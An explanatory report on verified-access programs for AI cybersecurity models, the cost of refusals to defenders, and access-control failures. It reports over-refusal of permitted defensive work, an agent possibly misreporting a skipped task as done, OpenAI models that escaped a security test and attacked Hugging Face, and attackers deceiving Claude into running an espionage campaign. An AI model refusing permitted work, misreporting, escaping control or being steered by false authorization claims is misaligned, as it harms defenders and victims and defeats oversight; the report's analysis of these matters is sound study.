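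With OpenAI, the firm needs Daybreak Red to write exploits. Its testers may work on systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But OpenAI bars "customer-facing workflows" and doesn't say whether that includes an ordinary penetration test for a client, so the firm would be wise to describe this work in its application. If OpenAI approves the application, the testers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber and get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra.

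#### A hospital's security team

Defense Access suits the hospital that uses Lettertray, because its staff mainly need to find vulnerable servers, study intrusions and check patches. The hospital can prove its identity with a registration number and doesn't need to show that anyone holds an offensive security certificate. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and Anthropic says it suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

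The technical setup may be harder than the paperwork. A hospital that connects Claude to its own security software has to replace long-lived API keys by December 15, and someone has to assign access to the right employees. Larger hospitals may have staff for this. If the hospital hires outside penetration testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply, so the hospital doesn't need Red Team Access for them.

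Daybreak Blue covers much the same work. The hospital's administrator submits the application, then turns on access for the security team. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations and nonprofits to request subsidized access but doesn't guarantee it.

Both programs work best for hospitals that apply before they need help, because a hospital that first applies during a break-in may lose valuable time. Anthropic's two-day target is short for an ordinary application but long for a team watching an intruder move between servers, and OpenAI doesn't promise a particular time.

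Small hospitals may do better with a product that runs the model for them. Claude Security can scan code with Mythos, but it requires an Enterprise plan, and many hospitals have little code of their own to scan. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to put Mythos into tools that hospitals already use. Anthropic (2026) has started a program that sends engineers to critical infrastructure operators, beginning with power, water, transport and government systems.

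### What the checks establish

The programs combine several kinds of evidence, and none of it directly shows what a person plans to do.

| Check | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie | The applicant's identity | Who uses the account later |
| Business registration and company email | The organization's existence and the applicant's link to it | What the organization really does |
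| Certificates, CVE credits and test reports | Competence | How the person will use that skill |
| A promise to test only with permission | Awareness of the rule | Whether a particular owner agreed |
| Hardware key | Possession of the registered device | Whether its holder is the approved person |

Competence checks can favor a dangerous applicant. A criminal who is good at finding flaws can earn a CVE credit by reporting one and keep the next one secret to use in an attack. Requiring competence still makes sense because an inexperienced tester can damage a client's systems by mistake, but competence is weak evidence of honesty.

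Authorization is difficult to check because it applies to a particular target at a particular time. A redacted contract can show that a client hired the firm last spring, but not that the hospital whose server appears in today's prompt has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams for a general confirmation that somebody approves each test beforehand. OpenAI also requires users to have permission, but its list of internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber only limits where requests come from, not which systems users target.

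Developers could make this check stricter by asking the owner of each system to confirm a test before the model helps with it. A penetration tester could then use the model only on systems covered by the contract. But this would slow down urgent work, and a malware analyst often has no target whose owner could give permission. The model would also need a reliable way to tell which system its output would affect, because an exploit written for a practice server may work equally well on a hospital's server.

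Intent is even harder to verify, because it can change after approval. The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose stops only people who admit that purpose. Monitoring can reveal suspicious behavior, but an authorized intrusion and a criminal one may produce nearly the same record.

Anthropic's program rules and OpenAI's Daybreak overview do not give the number of applicants, approvals or removals for misuse. These figures would help show whether the checks work. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

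## What refusals cost defenders

Defenders outside the access programs get only the help that a model's filters allow. A study of student defenders' requests suggests how often models refuse legitimate work, and a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a refusal can affect defenders during an attack.

### Requests from a defense competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each a single request and its answer. The answers came from three models released in 2024. Since the students had permission to do everything they asked about, the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

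| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Hardening a system means changing its settings to make it harder to break into. Hardening had the highest refusal rate, even though few tasks are more plainly defensive.

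The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers could predict refusals little better than chance from attack words and claims of permission alone. They did much better with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The models were apparently refusing requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, not just reacting to particular words. Defenders' requests can resemble harmful ones because defenders have to ask about attacks.

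Software detected refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines". It also counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal. It would therefore have recorded a refusal when a model examined a file and reported that it was potentially malicious, which may have inflated the refusal figure for malware analysis.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had flagged half of them as refusals, but the reviewers flagged only 35%, so Campbell and colleagues treat their published rates as upper limits. The overall rate of 12.2% could still be about right, even though many individual labels are wrong, because the software also missed some refusals. It agreed with the reviewers on 80% of the answers, which means there were about 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged answers and five missed refusals among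 the other 100. In the full set, the software flagged only about one answer in eight. If 5% of the unflagged answers were also refusals, they would roughly make up for the false alarms.

### Telling the model you have permission

Students sometimes mentioned that they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a sign of authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. When a request with such a sign also contained an attack word, they refused 50%, but this group probably had only about ten requests, judging by the published percentages.

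The labels make this comparison less reliable. The software counted "pentest", "our network" and "defender" as signs of authorization, so it would have labeled a student's question about how to turn off Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, as a claim of authorization. A model might refuse that request for other reasons.

A second test partly deals with this problem. The researchers had a model rewrite requests to remove the signs of authorization but keep the technical task, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. Llama refused the original request but answered the rewritten one. Some of the drop may be chance, since models can answer differently on a second try, and Campbell and colleagues don't describe resending the original requests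 for comparison. The example also shows that some of these "defensive" requests were for tools an attacker would want.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them up. If so, honest defenders can be worse off for saying they have permission. But training models to believe such claims would help attackers who lie.

This is a good argument for checking users outside the conversation. When a developer has verified an account, the user doesn't have to persuade the model, and the operator can relax the filters for that account. Campbell and colleagues want models to judge intent from longer conversations. That could help with clumsy refusals, but a patient user can also lie throughout a long conversation.

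The study can't show how today's commercial models respond to claims of permission. Saebo and colleagues found that separate filters now cause almost all of those models' refusals, and the filters may treat such claims differently. The data also contain only single requests, so they don't show what happened after a refusal. A student could have rephrased the question, but an automated agent might skip the step and report that it had finished the job.

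The study also does not show how much the refusals hurt the teams. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

The intruder at Hugging Face used a rigged dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught the break-in with the help of language models that sort its security alerts.

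The responders then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of the attack, identify the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked it. It contained live attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control the compromised machines.

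Hugging Face's first account didn't name the models. A later technical timeline identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The newsletter tl;dr sec points out that the timeline doesn't mention anyone trying OpenAI's models.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on their own machines. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Cisco Talos, a security research group, says in *The safety penalty* (2026) that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open-weight models, and Cisco Talos doubts that most organizations could have made the same switch.

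The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off for the test. Hugging Face was therefore right that the attacker had fewer restrictions than the responders. But the case doesn't show that criminals get past the filters on public models, because these models were running without them.

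*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the incident David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that America had no reason to limit its models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is persuasive for reading attack logs, because a refusal does little to stop an attacker who can use a free model that does the task well. It is much less persuasive for tasks at which the restricted models are far better. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) makes the narrower point that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had refused to help.

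### Would verified access have helped?

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access program only after the attack, when Hugging Face was already using open-weight models to investigate. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't mention applying to OpenAI's program or to Anthropic's. Anthropic's program mattered more because the blocked models were Claude models.

Both companies had programs that could reduce refusals for incident response work. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, says the programs covered malware analysis and that some applicants reported approval within a business day. The programs already existed when Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

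Even a one-business-day wait for approval would have been slow for Hugging Face, because the analysis took only hours. An application sent on a Saturday might not have been answered until Monday. Approval could still have helped with later stages of the investigation, but only an account approved beforehand would have been useful from the start.

An approved account might not have been enough either. Anthropic's program at the time covered Opus but not Fable, and WWT says both programs still blocked command-and-control work (remotely controlling compromised machines) for everyone. Hugging Face's logs were full of command-and-control traffic, so a filter that blocked studying this traffic as well as producing it could have stopped part of the analysis even for a verified responder.

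WWT reports that some malware now contains text designed to trigger refusals, which can make a defender's model stop reading it. Waiting until an incident to apply for verified access may therefore be getting more dangerous. WWT advises every company that defends software to have at least one verified account before it needs one. In the break-even calculation, the share of defenders admitted, *f*, should exclude defenders who apply only after an attack has begun.

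OpenAI responded to the incident by urging other defenders to apply for Trusted Access. Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access, which both cover incident response, followed in August and October. Both companies were already expanding their programs, so the timing doesn't prove that the incident led to these tiers.

### Keeping the evidence in-house

Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs inside the company. This would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had answered every request. A hospital's logs, for example, might contain patients' names as well as passwords, and sending them to an AI provider during a break-in creates another copy to protect.

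Verified access doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, since Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data about their use. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Following that advice is hard for an organization without spare hardware or people who know how to run a model. Cisco Talos notes that buying suitable processors can take months. It suggests cheaper arrangements, such as using a hosted model for most work and automatically sending refused requests to a smaller model that the organization controls. Industry groups could also share the cost of a model. Hospitals might find that easier than each running their own, but they would have to agree on rules for using it, and many might need it at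 once during a widespread attack.

### How often current filters intervene

The Hugging Face case shows that filters on 2026 models blocked real defensive work, but one case can't show how often this happens. The competition data give a rate, but for older models. The developers' own figures are more recent, though most are counts of blocked requests that don't separate out the legitimate ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the filter blocks requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On June 30 it announced a new filter that stopped Amazon's jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that this filter would also flag more harmless coding and debugging.

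Fable's filters blocked Hugging Face's responders about two weeks later. The stricter filter may have contributed, but Opus blocked the analysis too, and logs full of working exploit code might well have triggered the older filter.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its filters sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers saw this happen 100% of the time on one test, ProgramBench.

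These figures are compatible because most people who use Fable don't work in security. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions involve incident response, and the filters interrupt 90 of those and no others. The overall interruption rate is only 0.9%, but responders can hardly use the model. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how much the filters hinder defenders.

Anthropic estimates from its own tests that the filters on Opus 5 will intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The Opus 5 filters block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Defenders need such searches when they don't have the source code of the software they rely on. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests by default. Customers who connect their own software to Opus 5 have to turn this fallback on. If they haven't, an automated investigation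 may stop when a request is flagged.

The newest figures are for Fable 5.2, released in November, which had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The new safeguards are just as robust, according to Anthropic. If that is true and users were asking for similar things, more than half of the cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.1 stopped requests that Anthropic didn't need to stop. This estimate of false refusals is indirect and depends on Anthropic's own tests of robustness.

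Incident responders may not have gained much from the improvement, and programmers trying to write safer code may notice it more. Pogorelec reports that Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Anthropic said in October that its public models "block most cyber work", while it tried to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding.

Developers could measure more directly how much refusals hinder defenders by running the public filter on the requests of verified users who consent, without letting it block anything. Security experts would then review what the filter would have stopped, which would give a false-refusal rate for each kind of work, including incident response. Organizations can start by recording how often models refuse their staff, as Cisco Talos recommends.

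## What restricted access did for defenders and attackers

The first companies in Project Glasswing had been searching their own code with Claude Mythos Preview for months when Anthropic's filters stopped Hugging Face's responders in July 2026. Software companies publish most of the serious flaws they fix, and governments and security firms record which of those flaws attackers use. Mosk (2026) used these records in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* to estimate what early access did for the companies that had it, and whether attackers benefited from the extra disclosures.

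### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Each flaw counts toward the company whose product it affects. A flaw in Chrome, for example, counts toward Google, even though databases also list the operating systems that Chrome runs on. To see which flaws attackers had used, Mosk checked two catalogs, one from the US agency CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

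The firms with access are Glasswing's 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. These firms could still use Chinese models, so the comparison isn't between firms with AI and firms without it.

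The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch. If Mosk had looked only at the partners before and after the launch, the model's estimated effect would have included any change that affected the whole industry. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would mostly have reflected the size of companies like Microsoft.

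Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without access goes from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. If the first firm would also have grown by 50% without the model, it would have reached 45. It disclosed twice that many, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling. Mosk does this calculation with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences: log 3 − log 1.5 = log 2, or about 0.69.

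The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that directly, so the study's reliability depends on how strong the reasons for the assumption are.

### What the firms disclosed

Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it. In the main estimate (0.784), access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more per firm, from an average of 29 a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password or the victim's help roughly doubled.

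AI models are especially good at finding memory errors like the one in Lettertray, because a crash confirms the error. But the partners also disclosed about twice as many flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, so the model was apparently useful for more than the easiest kind of search.

The companies were probably finding new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. A company reserves a CVE number before publishing the record, and the median wait between the two steps fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that had waited more than 90 days also did not increase relative to those at Chinese firms. However, a company can reserve the number late, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that it repaired flaws faster.

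It is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. At the average partner, flaws credited to its own staff rose from about four a month to 32, as one would expect if the model helped them. But flaws credited to outsiders, who had no access to the model, rose from about 18 to 54. Outsiders account for more of the raw increase than the companies' own staff, even though researchers who had concentrated on these companies were shifting to other code. Many records name no finder, and some of those flaws were probably found internally. Still, something besides Mythos Preview must also have increased disclosures, and publicly available AI models are an obvious candidate.

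### Would disclosures have risen anyway?

Anthropic chose its partners from the largest producers of widely used software. Such companies might have increased their disclosures faster than Chinese firms even without Mythos Preview. Mosk tested this by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. The partners' disclosures also did not diverge significantly from those of Chinese firms in the months before the partners got the model.

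The size of the estimate depends a good deal on the comparison, as the table shows. The percentages are conversions of Mosk's estimates.

| Comparison | Months covered | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| 27 larger or better-known Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change in February 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | +63% |
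| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% |

The third row adjusts for Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February. Chinese firms couldn't use that model either, so the main estimate for Mythos Preview may include some of Opus 4.6's effect. Allowing for a change in February cuts the estimated effect of Mythos Preview by almost half. This correction may be too large, because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the February adjustment removes some of the effect of that early use. The main estimate counts March as a month without access, which makes the effect look slightly smaller than it was.

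Later public models such as Opus 5 raise the same problem, because Chinese firms couldn't use them either. So by late summer, the comparison with China measures access to American models in general as well as to Mythos.

The 26 large firms outside China are a better comparison in this respect, because they could use the same public models as the partners. The 40% estimate is probably closer to what Mythos Preview itself added in its first two months. It is also less certain, because it passes only one of Mosk's two tests of statistical significance at the 5% level. The effect may have grown as companies learned to use the model, but Mosk had to end this comparison in May because Anthropic didn't name the organizations it added to Glasswing in June. For example, Oracle, one of the 26, averaged 28 disclosures a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September, more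 than Microsoft or Google. It might have joined Glasswing in June, or it might have achieved this with other tools.

China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Since 2021, Chinese vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the rules forbid sharing details with foreign organizations other than the vendor. The comparison measures changes, so constant rules don't distort it, but new restrictions after April 2026 would have made the partners' growth look larger. Mosk found no sign of new restrictions. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and the share published by independent organizations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, hardly changed. Public records can't show whether Chinese authorities withheld other flaws entirely.

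Using a simpler count, Epoch AI also found a sharp rise: disclosures of high-severity and critical flaws at 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI suggests that spending may explain part of this, since Anthropic offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had used them as heavily. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools.

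Mosk's study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money either, because the launch partners got both. The combined effect may be what matters to a company deciding whether to join an access program, but the distinction is important for a developer deciding whether to keep a capability in its model, because the developer could instead give defenders generous credits for a weaker model.

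### Whether repairs kept up

Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI is moving the bottleneck from discovery to the work that follows: checking reports, writing and reviewing patches, and shipping them. In their model, the cost of each accepted repair is

(generating reports + checking them + preparing repairs + reviewing and shipping them) ÷ number of genuine flaws

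Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $5,000. An engineer spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, which costs $200,000 in total, and finds that 200 are genuine. Preparing, reviewing and shipping a repair for each genuine report takes another 12 hours, which adds $240,000. The average repair costs $2,225, and making the search free would save only $25 of that.

A model that raised fewer false alarms would help more. If 800 of the 1,000 reports were genuine, the cost per repair would fall to about $1,460. But the engineers would need 9,600 hours for repairs instead of 2,400, which a small open-source project may not have. Pesoli and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in open source, where AI can multiply reports while maintainers' time and funding stay the same.

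Large companies seem to have kept up with repairs so far. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and attributed 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos. Mosk measured repair times using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the date. Mosk found no slowdown in Glasswing vendors' repairs of these flaws relative to other vendors, and the results rule out one of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software, still shipped fixes for the partners' flaws in a median of one day.

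These measurements cover only flaws that companies have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's covers more organizations and some flaws in a company's internal systems may never get a CVE. But the difference is so large that many flaws were probably waiting for repair. If so, the queue of undisclosed flaws could have kept growing while published repair times stayed the same, and Pesoli and colleagues would then be right about the bottleneck.

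A patch also doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when customers applied it. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organizations to prepare for a wave of patches addressing decades of technical debt. Each patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. More disclosures could therefore leave organizations that patch slowly worse off for a while, even as the software improves.

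### What attackers did with the disclosures

If attackers had learned a lot from the extra disclosures, they should have exploited more of the partners' flaws. Mosk first looked at the share of flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. The table gives the change in this share for firms with access, in percentage points, and the share before access in brackets.

| Share of the partners' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms outside China |
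|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.92 (1.42%) | −0.61 (1.64%), not significant |
| Exploited within three months | −0.78 (1.73%), not significant | −1.24 (1.89%) |
| Exploited by the day of disclosure | −0.85 (1.20%) | −0.87 (1.42%) |

The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, and the share exploited within three months fell by about as much relative to the other large firms. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established because only 13 firms had access.

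A fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can give a false impression of safety. If companies disclose 500 flaws in a month and attackers exploit seven, the share is 1.4%. If the companies then get a better model and disclose 1,100, and attackers again exploit seven, the share falls to about 0.6%, but attackers are exploiting as many flaws as before. Even if they exploited ten, the share would still fall, to about 0.9%, although attacks had increased.

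Both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Total disclosures had grown, so these flaws made up a smaller share. The added flaws seem to have been ones that attackers weren't using.

That is still moderately good news, since the extra disclosures could have caused a wave of attacks. A widely used system for predicting exploitation rated the added flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the other large firms. Attackers may have lacked the time or the need to exploit all the available flaws.

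However, the finding that the number of flaws exploited did not change is imprecise, and the "after" period includes only flaws published in April and May. For exploitation within three months, Mosk's estimate is compatible with a change between a fall of about two thirds and a rise of about 40%. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true for flaws exploited within two or three months, but the range for one month extends beyond a doubling.

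#### Zero-days

Most of the fall in the exploited share came from a drop in zero-day exploitation (last row of the table). The share of the partners' flaws exploited as zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms. Early access could do most to prevent these attacks, because customers have no patch to install when the attacks begin.

A lower zero-day share doesn't show that the partners were finding flaws before attackers could. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, but they find other flaws by scanning code, so scanning more code lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of zero-days, and Mosk found no significant change in that number.

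It may be too early to see a fall in zero-days. The partners had only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months. Repairing a flaw that an attacker would have found in 2027 won't change the data from 2026.

The exploitation records also have weaknesses. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. Within three months, Mosk could count only eight exploited flaws at Chinese firms, against 59 at the partners, so the other large firms are the more useful comparison. Some partners also help detect attacks, so a change in their monitoring could affect the counts, although CISA's catalog alone shows the same pattern.

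### How far behind open-weight models are

The undisclosed flaws in the partners' code become more dangerous once attackers have a model that can find them too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how long defenders have before models with similar skills are free to download.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used, released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

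Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. It sometimes refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

These comparisons don't show how long it takes to catch up with a model like Mythos Preview, which was much better than the public models of its time. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Mosk takes these figures mainly from a US government assessment. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. An open-weight model that stayed the usual distance behind the trend might therefore take longer than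 usual to match it.

A newer Epoch AI estimate gives little sign that the lag is disappearing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The closed models include public ones as well as those reserved for approved users, so this gap is not exactly the lead that restricted access protects.

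Half a year can make a large difference at the current pace of progress. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models could take over a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, they succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Defenders who get such models early can test their networks against attacks that most criminals can't yet carry out.

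### The rise in attacks with AI

In early November 2026, British officials described a surge in the flaws companies were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorized testers. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the frameworks faster and more exhaustive than people working without such tools,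 and cheap to run on a large scale. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

The FBI issued a similar warning on December 5. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says that attackers have used AI in campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Under a presidential order, the FBI now calls AI "super intelligence", so the title doesn't mean the attackers had an unusually powerful model. The attackers tried common passwords on many accounts, reused stolen credentials and combined small configuration mistakes to gain control of systems. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous"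 attacks involving automated AI tools.

These warnings are consistent with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws hardly changed. That finding covers flaws published by May, and the reported rise began in September. The catalogs Mosk used also leave out attacks that don't exploit a known software flaw (a CVE), such as when an AI agent guesses a hospital's password or finds a storage server that someone left open. Such attacks can increase a great deal without raising the number of exploited flaws.

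Neither agency gives a count, so the warnings also don't show how large the rise was. The frameworks are noisy, which affects what investigators notice. The FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in network traffic and file names. Attackers who leave such traces are easy to identify as AI users, but more careful ones may never appear in the reports.

### Which models attackers are using

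The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to hosted models. The FBI names Artex in its description of the attacks but doesn't name a model. Neither agency says what share of attacks used open models.

Some attackers misuse public commercial models. Anthropic has analyzed how they do this and adjusted its classifiers in response. It found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in their ability to coordinate an attack, and no longer in technical skill. A framework like Artex supplies some of that coordination. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models as well as the most advanced ones.

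There is no comparable evidence that gated models such as Mythos caused the rise. The attacks the NCSC and FBI described didn't require such a model, since an intruder with a stolen password has little need to exploit a difficult memory error. The NCSC says the tools gave attackers no new capability, which suggests that attackers were automating familiar methods rather than using open-weight models that had caught up with Mythos. The timing would also fit the arrival of such open-weight models, since Mythos Preview came out about five months before the reported rise.

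In the break-even calculation, *s* is the share of harm that attackers could still do with substitutes. For attacks on weak passwords and badly configured servers, *s* is probably high, and neither an identity check nor capability removal at Anthropic would prevent many of them. For finding new flaws in heavily tested software, *s* is probably lower because open-weight models lag behind. Verified access can therefore delay the most sophisticated attacks while common ones continue to rise.

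### General release or removal instead

Mosk's study compares companies that had a restricted model with companies that didn't. It provides no direct evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

More defenders could then have searched their code, including smaller software companies and independent researchers. Attackers could also have used the model to find new flaws and to exploit the thousands of known ones that the partners hadn't yet repaired. The stable number of exploited flaws doesn't show that restriction prevented this harm, because attackers might also have been slow to use a public release. Mosk has no comparison group of attackers who had access.

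Removing security knowledge would have caused defenders to miss some of the extra discoveries, but the study can't show how many. The results for Opus 5 suggest that defenders might still have made many of them if security tasks had merely been left out of training.

Removing Mythos Preview's security knowledge would have made people safer in 2026 than restricting access to it only if attackers stole the restricted model's weights or got past the access controls.

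## How access controls have failed

People have got past Anthropic's controls by lying to a model, by opening fraudulent accounts and by using a contractor's access. Controls have also failed when a developer or the US government cut off users who had done nothing wrong. The remedy depends on which part of the controls failed, since improving identity checks doesn't strengthen a weak filter.

### False claims and fraudulent accounts

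In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Among other deceptions, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was helping with defensive testing. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, and the attackers got into a few of their targets.

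The attackers made this claim to the model, which couldn't check it. Anthropic now requires outside evidence before it gives a firm this kind of help. A state could build a convincing front company, but that takes much longer than typing a claim into a prompt. Hardware keys would not have stopped the attackers if they were using their own accounts.

Removing Claude's security knowledge might have limited the damage, since Claude wrote exploit code and collected passwords during the campaign. It would also have hurt the response to the attack, because Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data they gathered.

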